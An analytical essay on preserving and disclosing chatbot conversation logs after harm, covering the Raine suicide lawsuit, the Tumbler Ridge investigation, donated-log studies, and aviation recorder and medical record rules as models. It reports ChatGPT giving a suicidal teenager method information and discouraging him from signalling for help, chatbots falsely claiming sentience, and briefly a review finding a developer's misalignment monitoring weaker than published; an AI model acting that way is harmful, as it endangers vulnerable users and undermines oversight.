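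The dates are mostly hidden too, but the period for one account ends on the day of the shooting in February, and the period for the other also ends that month. OpenAI had banned one of the accounts the previous June, so the police may have wanted to know about any later activity on it, such as attempts to log in.

The public therefore can't see what Van Rootselaar asked ChatGPT, how it replied, or whether its answers gave her anything she could use. The descriptions of the two accounts, the witness statements and seven pages about her social media activity are redacted. The documents also don't show whether OpenAI met the deadline.

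Paquin gave two reasons for secrecy. Publicity could influence the investigation, the coroner's inquest and a possible public inquiry, and details of a mass killing can inspire imitators, as those of the 1999 Columbine school shooting did. The first reason should weaken as the investigation proceeds, although in July the RCMP said it had still not ruled out charges. The second is persuasive for anything that resembles a plan of attack, but a copycat probably couldn't use the dates of an OpenAI account.

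The victims' lawsuits may reveal more. Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and 30 people who were at the school filed further suits in San Francisco on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the flagged chats a credible threat and recommended calling the RCMP, but that executives responsible for the company's public image overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations or politics influenced the decision, and says that Chris Lehane, the executive the plaintiffs blame, was not involved.

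To resolve that dispute, the plaintiffs will need both the conversations and the records of the June 2025 review, including who read the chats and what they recommended. A production order for a user's account might not cover those records, but discovery can. The plaintiffs are in much the same position as Adams's estate when seeking the chats themselves, because they represent the shooter's victims and can't consent on the shooter's behalf.

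British Columbia's chief coroner has also ordered an inquest, which will examine the role of AI and doesn't have to wait for the police. According to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, a jury of five to seven people will hear witnesses in public. The jury can recommend changes but can't find anyone legally responsible. The inquest may have trouble hearing from the people who reviewed the account, because a Canadian coroner can't easily compel witnesses in California.

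## What published excerpts show and what only the full record can

The public rarely reads a whole chat history. It usually reads passages chosen by a lawyer, a journalist or the user. Soelberg, for example, picked which of his conversations to film for YouTube. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, both sides have his chat history and draw opposite conclusions from it.

### Two accounts of the same chats

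Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices, and they sued OpenAI and Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers Jay Edelson and colleagues, quotes exchanges in which ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods, told him that he didn't "owe" his parents his survival, and offered to help him write a note. By then, Adam had told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts.

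OpenAI doesn't appear to dispute that ChatGPT wrote these replies. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it objects that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI also blamed Adam for failing to heed warnings, and other people for failing to respond to obvious signs of distress.

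The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The parents' lawyers quote Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and they acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources. According to the Oman Observer, his father saw such messages "again and again" when he read the chats. So it is fairly clear that ChatGPT sent Adam both harmful replies and referrals to help, and that he was at risk before he started using it. The dispute is about how much each fact matters. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't clear OpenAI of responsibility, because a chatbot can do the most damage to someone who is already vulnerable.

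Published counts of ChatGPT's warnings differ. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own* describes a Washington Post analysis that found 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the family's lawyers. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 also includes advice to turn to trusted people, so both numbers could be right. An outsider would need the list of replies behind each number to check them.

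According to the complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence, and the weekly number rose from two or three in December to over 20 by April. If 100 referrals each followed a different flagged message, roughly a quarter of the flagged messages led to a referral. But a user's export doesn't include filter scores, so the lawyers may have produced these scores later by running the messages through OpenAI's publicly available filter. In that case, the scores would show what the filter could detect, although only OpenAI's activity log could establish what it flagged at the time and whether anyone at the company read an alert.

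No court has yet decided which account is right. The case has been part of the coordinated California proceeding since February 2026. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that on 24 July plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the litigation for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in the same court, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

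### Fifteen quotations from 5,000 replies

Suppose a chatbot gave one user 5,000 replies, and the user's lawyers quote 15 harmful ones in a complaint. A reader may want to know how often the chatbot gave harmful replies. The table compares a chatbot that did so 10% of the time with one that did so 0.5% of the time.

| | 10% harmful | 0.5% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies in the full log | 500 | 25 |
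| Harmful replies quoted in the complaint | 15 | 15 |
| Harmful replies expected in a random 200 | 20 | 1 |
| Chance that a random 200 includes none | Less than one in a billion | 36% |

The lawyers could find 15 harmful replies to quote in their complaint whether the log contained 25 or 500, so readers can learn almost nothing about the rate from those quotations. They can learn a little, since the worst 15 of 500 harmful replies will probably be worse than the worst 15 of 25. A random sample is far more informative. If 18 of 200 randomly chosen replies were harmful, the lower rate could be ruled out, because a log with only 25 harmful replies would yield more than three in such a sample less than 2% of the time.

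OpenAI's figure has the same weakness, because the company has published the number of referrals without the number of messages that called for one. One hundred referrals would be 2% of 5,000 replies, but most of those replies might be about chemistry homework. The chatbot did well if 110 of the user's messages called for a referral, but it failed nine times out of ten if 1,000 did.

The lawyers were entitled to choose the worst replies, since a complaint is supposed to set out the facts that support the claim. Sometimes a few replies are enough. If a chatbot gave a child dangerous instructions, that reply matters whatever the other 4,999 were like, just as a car maker can't answer a claim about a brake failure by counting the times the brakes worked. The rate of harmful replies matters for judging whether the company should have noticed the problem, or whether a later version of the model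 is safer.

### Why the order of replies matters

Even a correct rate can mislead. If a user asks for the same dangerous information four times, and the chatbot refuses three times and answers once, it behaved safely 75% of the time but the user still got the information.

In a similar exchange from March 2025, Adam asked about a method, and the complaint summarises ChatGPT's first response in brackets as "Initially resists, providing crisis resources". Adam then wrote that he was building a character, and ChatGPT answered in detail, which the complaint quotes at length. OpenAI could count the first response among its referrals and cite Adam's second message as an attempt to get around the safeguards. But according to the complaint, ChatGPT had offered, just before that message, to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. Readers can't judge who introduced the excuse without seeing the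 messages in order, including the full text of the response that the lawyers summarised in five words.

The timing of referrals matters just as much, and the total doesn't show it. If ChatGPT had made 90 of 100 referrals before February and ten in the last ten weeks, its safeguards would have weakened as the danger grew. The reverse pattern would support OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT kept urging Adam to get help.

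ChatGPT's safeguards may have weakened as Adam's conversations with it grew longer. *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations because some of the safety training may lose its effect. It also describes a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions, but the researchers didn't test extended conversations. The parents' lawyers cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on questions about self-harm instructions asked one at a time and 73.5% in longer dialogues. The two OpenAI tests may have used different questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. None of these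 tests shows how ChatGPT behaved in Adam's conversations.

Filters can also miss danger that is clear only from the sequence of messages. Shortly before his death, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations. According to the complaint, OpenAI's filter scored it 0% for self-harm risk. Someone who saw only the scores would find nothing alarming at the most dangerous point in the log, although a person who had read the earlier messages would have understood the photograph at once.

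The complaint is also inconsistent about timing. Its introduction places the exchange about what Adam owed his parents five days before his death, while a later passage dates it to the early hours of 10 April, the day before. This may be a drafting error, and it doesn't make the reply less disturbing. But the date affects how directly someone could connect the reply with his death, and a timestamp would settle which date is right.

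### The rule of completeness

Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence deals with quotations taken out of context. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that the jury also hear any other part, or any other statement, that it should in fairness consider at the same time. The other side doesn't have to wait for its own turn to present evidence, by which time the first impression may have stuck. Since December 2023, the rule has also allowed this material in over a hearsay objection, which is an objection to using someone's out-of-court words to prove that what they said is true.

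The Raines sued in a state court, so a California rule applies instead. When one side introduces part of a conversation, Section 356 of the state's Evidence Code lets the other side bring in the rest on the same subject, and anything else needed to understand that part. It covers any "conversation, or writing", which suits a chat log. The federal rule applies to a "statement", which the federal rules elsewhere define as something a person asserts. A lawyer might dispute whether a chatbot's reply counts, though a judge would probably treat the transcript as one document. That question could arise in the federal suit by Soelberg's estate.

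If the Raines' lawyers read the March exchange to a jury, OpenAI could have the full refusal read out too, and probably other referrals from the same evening. It would have more trouble introducing all the referrals from earlier months at that point, though it could still offer them later in its own case. A court would normally exclude conversations about geometry.

These rules apply only to evidence in court. Most people will form their view of the case from a complaint, a company's blog post or a newspaper article, none of which has to include the other side's passages. Even at trial, lawyers will have to select passages, because a jury can't realistically hear everything. At 150 words each, 5,000 replies come to 750,000 words, which would take about 83 hours to read aloud, not counting the user's own messages. The two sides could agree on a random sample to show what was typical and every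 message from the last two weeks to show the sequence, then argue about the rest.

### Sealed transcripts

When OpenAI answered the lawsuit, it filed the transcripts under seal, so the court could read them but the public couldn't. It said it had also limited how much sensitive evidence it quoted. This protected Adam's privacy, but it meant that nobody outside the case could do the "full reading" OpenAI described to the public.

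The family then asked for less secrecy than the company had. In a 17 December 2025 update, OpenAI reported that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and said it would follow the court's decision. No public ruling on this appears to have followed, and the coordination order stayed the case seven weeks later. The public can't tell whether the sealed part contains details about Adam's brothers and sisters or passages that help OpenAI, though the judge can.

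California's court rules presume that filed records are open to the public. A judge can seal a record only after finding that secrecy would protect an overriding interest, that there is a substantial probability of harm to that interest if the record stays open, and that no less restrictive measure would prevent the harm. The rules generally don't cover material that the two sides exchange in discovery but never file as a basis for a ruling, so a conversation can stay private because neither side used it.

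Judges have opened other records in two cases against OpenAI, though none as personal as a teenager's account of wanting to die. In a Georgia defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host, a New York University legal clinic, which wasn't a party to the case, asked the court to unseal part of the file. Neither side opposed the request, and the court granted it in its *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) because nobody had shown that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest. In the newspapers' copyright case, Wang refused to seal filings that OpenAI said contained sensitive technical information, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

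The public has a strong interest in the Raine transcripts because millions of people use similar systems, and the records could help parents, researchers and lawmakers decide whether the safeguards work. Adam can no longer consent to their release, and US law gives the dead little privacy. His parents have the best claim to speak for him, but they are also plaintiffs trying to win a case. His chats covered girls and family drama, according to the Oman Observer, and the classmates and others he wrote about have an interest too, since they never agreed to be included. Publishing detailed discussion of suicide methods could also endanger readers.

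Publishing everything would be a mistake, but the court could release much more than excerpts. For example, it could publish a dated list of every exchange about self-harm, with the type of reply, any referral and any filter score. The list would leave out methods and other people's details. Readers could then check how many referrals there were and whether they became rarer. They would have to trust whoever classified the replies, so a neutral expert should do it, and both sides should be able to challenge the result.

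### Logs that users donate

Researchers can avoid relying on excerpts chosen by lawyers if users give them whole conversation histories. The Stanford-led study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and others had already appeared in news stories about delusions. Their logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person.

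The researchers coded the whole collection for 28 things that a user or chatbot might do in a message. They found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its own. They also confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. A reporter with the same logs could have filled an article with the most extreme exchanges, but the percentages show that some of this behaviour was routine in these histories.

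Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Safeguards may have weakened over time, as OpenAI has admitted they can, or users may have kept talking for longer because a chatbot claimed to love them. The order of messages could help separate these explanations. If the claims usually came early in long conversations, they may have helped keep users talking.

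The study can't show how common such spirals are. Its participants had to have been harmed, recognise the harm, and be willing to share very private records. It probably misses people who still believe what the chatbot told them, and people who died, unless a relative donated their logs. Users who had long, strange conversations and were fine had no reason to join a support group. With only 19 participants, one very heavy user can shift the percentages a lot. Donated exports also lack most of the activity log, so the researchers could describe the chatbot's behaviour much better than they could explain it.

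A broader sample reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom donated chats totaling 413,509 messages. People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship tended to report lower well-being. But nearly four in five participants donated no chats, and they may have had the most to hide. The study also can't show whether companion chatbots make people unhappy or unhappy people seek them out.

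### Figures that only the company can check

OpenAI has all its users' logs, so it doesn't need volunteers. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Tuquero (2025) applied these shares to the 800 million weekly users Altman had claimed and got about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

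These figures cover a far larger group than any donated collection, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them. But outsiders can't check how its software classified the conversations. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. Suppose 0.10% of users, or 800,000 people, have suicidal intent, and the software catches nine in ten of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. The reported share would be 0.15%. It would also be 0.15% if the true share were 0.30%, or 2.4 million people, and the software caught only half of them, with no false alarms.

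A weekly share also doesn't show whether the same people return each week. Over a year, 1.2 million a week could mean anything from 1.2 million people in constant crisis to more than 60 million people who each had one bad week. Most importantly for an investigator, the shares cover only what users wrote, not how ChatGPT replied. Adam would probably have counted as one user in the 0.15% whether ChatGPT had talked him into calling a helpline or helped him plan.

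An outside reviewer with confidential access can sometimes discover how far a company's public evidence differs from its unpublished evidence. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and it had little confidence that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

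METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have known this. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, such as not wanting to show people how to evade its monitors, but outsiders still can't judge those examples. METR's review is only one case, and it concerns a company's safety systems rather than an injured user. Still, it suggests that a neutral expert could read a sealed chat history in full and report whether the published excerpts give a fair impression, without publishing the rest.

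### What Adam would have done without ChatGPT

When the Raines sued, Edelson promised to prove to a jury that "Adam would be alive today" if not for decisions by OpenAI and Altman, according to Tech Justice Law. A complete log would help, but it can't prove that by itself. Under California law, a cause must be a substantial factor in the harm, and a factor usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. The jury therefore has to judge what would have happened if OpenAI and Altman had made different decisions.

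It also has to decide what to compare them with. Without a chatbot, Adam might have told a friend, searched the web for the same information, or told no one. The outcome might have been different if the chatbot had refused to discuss methods but continued the conversation, or if it had alerted his parents. The log doesn't record any of these alternatives. It can show that he received particular information from ChatGPT and later described acting on it, which is good evidence of how he came to act as he did. His search history and messages to friends might show whether he was also looking elsewhere.

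One exchange comes closest to showing what difference a reply made. Two weeks before he died, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. A better reply might have saved his life, but nobody can know whether he would have left the sign out or whether anyone would have seen it in time. By his own account in the chat, he had tried a few days earlier to get his mother to notice an injury, and she had said nothing.

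The fact that someone used a chatbot before a suicide is weak evidence that the chatbot was a cause. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at roughly the world average of 9 per 100,000 a year, that would be about 72,000 deaths a year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have discussed their plans with it.

Researchers could learn more by comparing large groups. Suppose a company gave a new safeguard to randomly chosen users, and their suicide rate was 8 per 100,000, compared with 10 among everyone else. The older system would then have caused two of every ten suicides among the people who kept it. But no family could win a lawsuit on that figure alone, because a civil court requires proof that the product more likely than not caused the particular death, and the figure puts that chance at only 20%.

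The logs could help tell those ten deaths apart. If one person died an hour after the chatbot encouraged them, and another died three months after last opening the app, the first death is much more likely to be one of the two. The jury would still have to judge how much more likely, and would also need evidence from people who knew those who died.

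## What flight recorders do that chat logs do not

The law sets in advance what an aircraft must record, who must protect the recording and who may listen to it, so investigators don't have to persuade the airline to share its records after a crash. No such system exists for chatbots, which is partly why Suzanne Adams's estate had to go to court to ask for her son's conversations. Aviation's system can fail too. In January 2024, a recording was lost in much the same way as a deleted chat is lost by a chatbot provider.

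### From the cockpit to the investigator

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores the pilots' conversation, radio calls and sounds such as alarms. US rules list 88 values that the data recorder must capture on airliners built since August 2002, including time, altitude and airspeed. An airline can record more, but it can't omit a required value, even one that might reflect badly on it. Under current standards, the recorders' memory must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C.

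The duty to preserve the recordings begins with the accident, so no lawyer's letter is needed. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, makes the aircraft's operator responsible for the recordings until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody or releases them. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate airlines. The operator must also keep its internal documents about the accident until the NTSB lets it discard them. The same duties apply after some events in which nobody was hurt, such as a near-collision on a runway.

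Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB can't release the sound from a cockpit voice recorder, but it must publish any part of the transcript that it decides is relevant. It does this at a public hearing or, if it holds none, when it releases most of its other factual reports. Staff who disclose the contents early face discipline, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019). The public therefore reads excerpts, as in the Raine case, but the NTSB chooses them, rather than the company or the victims' lawyers.

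### Why investigators don't assign blame

Annex 13 to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents and incidents. The current edition is *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the annex's principle that the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

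Pilots who expect to lose their jobs or go to prison over what they say will tell investigators less, and the next crew may make the same mistake. An older edition of ICAO's Annex 13 therefore protects cockpit recordings, witness statements and medical information. A country may release them for purposes other than accident investigation only if its justice authorities decide that disclosure outweighs the harm to this investigation and future ones. The pilots' federation IFALPA would allow no other use in any circumstances.

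People suing in American courts can still obtain the recordings, but with difficulty. Suppose a passenger's widow sues an airline because she believes the pilots were chatting when a warning sounded, and the published transcript leaves out that minute. Another section of the U.S. Code normally bars her from demanding the recording in discovery. A judge can listen to it privately and order the NTSB or airline to hand it over if the widow needs it for a fair trial and the available transcript isn't enough. The judge must then limit its use to the lawsuit and keep it sealed if it becomes evidence.

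She also can't use the NTSB's report to win damages, although the agency's rules let her use its investigators' factual findings. Her lawyers have to use their own experts to prove fault. A family suing a chatbot company might not welcome this part of the aviation model, because an official explanation of the death would have limited use in court.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel covering an unused exit blew out. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reports that the voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound and continued recording while the aircraft had power.

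Under the airline's manual, pilots were supposed to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after an accident, but nobody did. By the time maintenance staff came to do it, the device had recorded over the whole flight with sounds from the parked plane. "There was nothing on the cockpit voice recorder," NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

The panel blew out at 5.12 pm, and the surviving audio begins at 6.31 pm, more than an hour after the landing. If the recorder held exactly two hours, it kept running until about 8.31 pm and recorded over the accident at about 7.12 pm. The crew and the airline therefore had more than an hour and a half on the ground to save that audio by pulling one circuit breaker.

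Although the audio was lost, the flight data survived, and the NTSB established from the wreckage and factory records that four bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. But the captain and a flight attendant had tried several times to talk over the interphone and failed. Without the audio, the NTSB couldn't determine whether noise was the only reason or whether the equipment or training also needed fixing.

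Boeing's procedures required workers to create a more important record, a removal record, when they opened the panel at the factory. Nobody created one, and none of the workers said they knew who had opened the panel. A longer retention period can't preserve a record that nobody made, so it wouldn't help if a chatbot provider didn't log which memory notes it supplied to the model.

The NTSB lists 22 investigations since 2018 that suffered because a recorder had overwritten its audio. Ten concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. A serious crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder and preserves the last two hours of audio. After a near miss, the aircraft may continue to its next destination while the recorder overwrites the audio of the incident. Chat logs lack this accidental protection, because a user's death doesn't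 stop the provider's deletion timer.

The NTSB first asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, to require better procedures for preserving recordings in 2002, and asked again after Flight 1282. In July 2026, FAA's *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026) recommended, but did not require, that airlines' manuals tell staff to pull the recorder's circuit breaker. Alaska's manual already contained that instruction before the accident, so adding it to other manuals may not achieve much. After the accident, the airline also made dispatchers and maintenance controllers responsible for preserving recordings. The NTSB thinks this would probably have saved the Flight 1282 recording, because it would have been lost only if several people had forgotten.

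### From two hours to 25

A longer recording is more reliable because it gives people more time to notice that something went wrong. The first required voice recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes, and later ones kept two hours. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a taxiway in San Francisco where other aircraft were waiting. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two of those aircraft before climbing away. By the time airline officials understood how serious this was, the recorder had erased its recording of the approach.

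The NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders the next year. ICAO and the EU already had rules that would require them on large new aircraft from 2021. The FAA proposed a similar rule in December 2023, a month before Flight 1282, and Congress made the requirement law in May 2024. Under the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, airliners built since 16 May 2025 must have the longer recorder, and existing ones must have it by 16 May 2030. Until then, some recordings could still disappear after two hours.

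FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) estimates that the longer recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of each new aircraft, a minor expense. But 37 commenters on the proposal raised privacy concerns. Pilots and their unions feared leaks, punishment, and employers misinterpreting private remarks. They also warned that crews might censor themselves, which is dangerous in a job that depends on people speaking up. A 25-hour recording can also include earlier flights unrelated to the accident. In older guidance, ICAO acknowledges that pilots may see these recorders as an invasion of privacy that other professions don't face.

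The FAA replied that it is already forbidden to use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, whatever the recordings' length. It decided that the benefit to investigations outweighed the privacy concerns. But it said it can't control what an airline does with a recording once the airline has it back, and told pilots to raise that with their employers, which is little help to pilots who fear their employer.

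Chat services face the same choice between longer records and privacy, but pilots have two protections that chat users lack. Federal rules already limited the use of cockpit recordings before the FAA lengthened them, and the recorder still erases everything after 25 hours of operation if nothing happens. When a court stopped OpenAI from deleting chats in 2025, users had to rely on a protective order that other people had negotiated. Aviation's example therefore supports a short retention period with a reliable way to stop deletion after harm, and offers little support for keeping everybody's chats for years.

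### The two systems compared

The table compares the rules for US airliners with the usual position of a consumer chatbot in the United States.

| | Airliner | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to record | Regulators | The provider |
| How long the record lasts | At least two hours of sound, rising to 25, and 25 hours of flight data | As long as the provider's policy says, often up to 30 days after a user deletes a chat |
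| What starts the duty to preserve | The accident or reportable incident | A lawsuit the provider should expect, or an order |
| Who takes custody | The NTSB | Usually nobody, so the provider keeps it |
| Who chooses the published excerpts | The NTSB | The user, the lawyers or the company |
| What a litigant can obtain | Unpublished recordings only if a fair trial requires them | Whatever a judge considers relevant and proportionate |

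The duty to preserve would be the easiest of these rules to copy. A law could require a provider to freeze an account as soon as it receives credible notice of a death or serious injury, even if nobody has mentioned a lawsuit. The freeze suggested earlier for bereaved relatives would then also cover serious injuries. Families wouldn't need to hire a lawyer or know that a deleted chat existed.

Investigators' custody of the evidence would be harder to copy from aviation. They can take a flight recorder away and read it in their own laboratory, but a chat log sits on the provider's servers, and they may be unable to interpret it without the provider's help. The NTSB also needs help from companies under scrutiny. Boeing's engineers, for example, calculated the forces on the panel of Flight 1282, but the NTSB had the panel and the data, so it could check their work. To do the same, someone investigating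 an AI system would need their own copy of the activity log, an explanation of its fields and access to the model version that gave the answers.

Independent investigation can be hard to secure in aviation too. The country where an accident happened normally investigates it, and that country may itself be under suspicion. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* reports that ICAO has changed Annex 13 because of concerns about accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference. A chatbot provider has a similar conflict of interest whenever it investigates its own product.

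### Where the comparison fails

Pilots are at work, have trained for emergencies and know that a recorder is running, while people talk to chatbots in bed at night about their marriages and illnesses. A cockpit recording may contain some gossip, but a year of someone's chats can contain nearly everything they would hide from their family. Rules that seem strict enough for workplace recordings may therefore not be strict enough for chat logs.

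Harm involving a chatbot can also develop over months, whereas the last 25 hours of recording cover most of what investigators need to hear after a plane accident. Adam Raine used ChatGPT regularly for about seven months, and a recording of his final day would have missed how he came to rely on it. It can even be unclear when the harm occurred, since a chatbot may strengthen someone's delusion gradually, with no single event like the panel blowing out.

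There are also far more cases to investigate. The NTSB opens well over a thousand aviation cases a year. Roughly 72,000 suicides a year would be expected among ChatGPT's weekly users even if the chatbot had no effect, and no agency could investigate them all. Reading every dead user's chats to find the relevant ones would also be a serious intrusion.

Finally, the argument for secrecy applies only partly to chat logs. Users may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect strangers to read their words, and the provider's safety staff might say less in interviews. But a model won't become less candid because a court can read its replies. A rule based on aviation could therefore protect users' messages and staff interviews much more strongly than the system's answers, though the answers often reveal what the user wrote. The provider might log less if its logs were easier to obtain, so the rule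 would also need to specify what the provider must record.

### Recorders for robots and cars

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. The recorder would continuously store what the machine sensed and relevant information about its internal state, so that investigators could work out why the machine acted as it did. Winfield and other colleagues later staged mock investigations of invented robot accidents and, in 2022, published a draft standard for such recorders in social robots.

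The proposal deals with machines that might otherwise leave no usable record. Chatbot providers have less need for a new recording device, because their servers already process every prompt and answer and can log them. They lack an outside rule on which parts to log and a neutral party entitled to collect the logs. The EU's logging duties for high-risk AI will partly provide such a rule from December 2027, but they mostly leave out general chatbots.

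A provider could limit how much it keeps by following the design of a car's event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of measurements around a crash, such as speed and braking, but no conversations. If an airbag goes off, the recorder locks that data so that later driving can't overwrite it. A 2024 US rule extends the recording period before a crash from five seconds to 20.

A chat provider could similarly lock the preceding weeks of messages when a filter detects an emergency. But the filter would have to interpret language and pictures, whereas an airbag sensor measures a physical force. Adam Raine's last photograph, which the complaint says scored 0%, would not have triggered the lock. The filter would also lock the private chats of other users because they were writing a novel.

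Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the recorder's data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need consent or a court order to see it, with exceptions that include federal safety investigations and emergency medical care. A similar law for chat logs would give a dead user's estate a much clearer claim to the full record. It would help the estates of people like Suzanne Adams less, because they would still need a court order to see somebody else's data.

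Owning the data also helps little if the company has the only copy you can find. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla had said it couldn't find data that the car had sent it just after the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's own computer. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. A chatbot user usually has no second copy of the activity log.

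### An investigator for AI incidents

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, partly modelled on the NTSB. Part of its job would be to investigate serious failures, which would require evidence that companies don't now have to keep. Ezell and colleagues have since recommended what AI developers should retain for incident investigators.

Such an agency could also study near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting them. For example, a chatbot might give someone a dangerous answer about their medication, but the person checks with a pharmacist and is fine. Nobody sues, and the log disappears on the usual schedule, as cockpit audio of a near-collision does. Yet that conversation could reveal the same fault as a fatal one, and the user could explain how they had understood the answer.

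In 2022 the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a cybersecurity body modelled on the NTSB. The board investigated a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email systems. In its 2024 report, it strongly criticised Microsoft but couldn't establish how the hackers had obtained a crucial signing key. Microsoft had said it no longer had logs with specific evidence of the theft because of its retention policies. The board also had no power to compel companies to give evidence, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members.

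An AI investigator would therefore need the power to freeze and copy logs, and enough independence to survive criticising a large company. It would also need a narrow remit at first, which could cover deaths and serious injuries where a user or relative asks for an investigation and there is some sign that the system's answers contributed. Families could then get an account of what happened from someone other than the company or their own lawyers. They should keep their right to seek the chats in court, because the investigator might close a case it decides has no wider lesson.

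## What medical record rules do that chat log rules do not

Months of conversation with a chatbot resemble a therapist's file more than a cockpit recording. A therapist's file is just as intimate, and relatives, coroners and courts often need it too, so health law specifies in some detail who may see it and how soon. Many people use chatbots in place of a therapist. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, cites survey data suggesting that more Americans may now get mental health support from ChatGPT than from any other provider.

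The main US rules come from HIPAA, a 1996 federal law that binds clinicians, health insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the information, so it covers a patient's description of suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that her hospital runs as part of her treatment, but not the same words typed into ChatGPT at home.

### A patient's right to a copy

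The rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§164.524 Access of individuals to protected health information* (2026) lets patients inspect and copy the records a provider uses to make decisions about them, for as long as the provider keeps those records. The provider has 30 days to respond and can take another 30 if it gives written notice. D3Rx's *HIPAA Right of Access Requests (45 CFR § 164.524)* counts 54 published federal enforcement actions over access.

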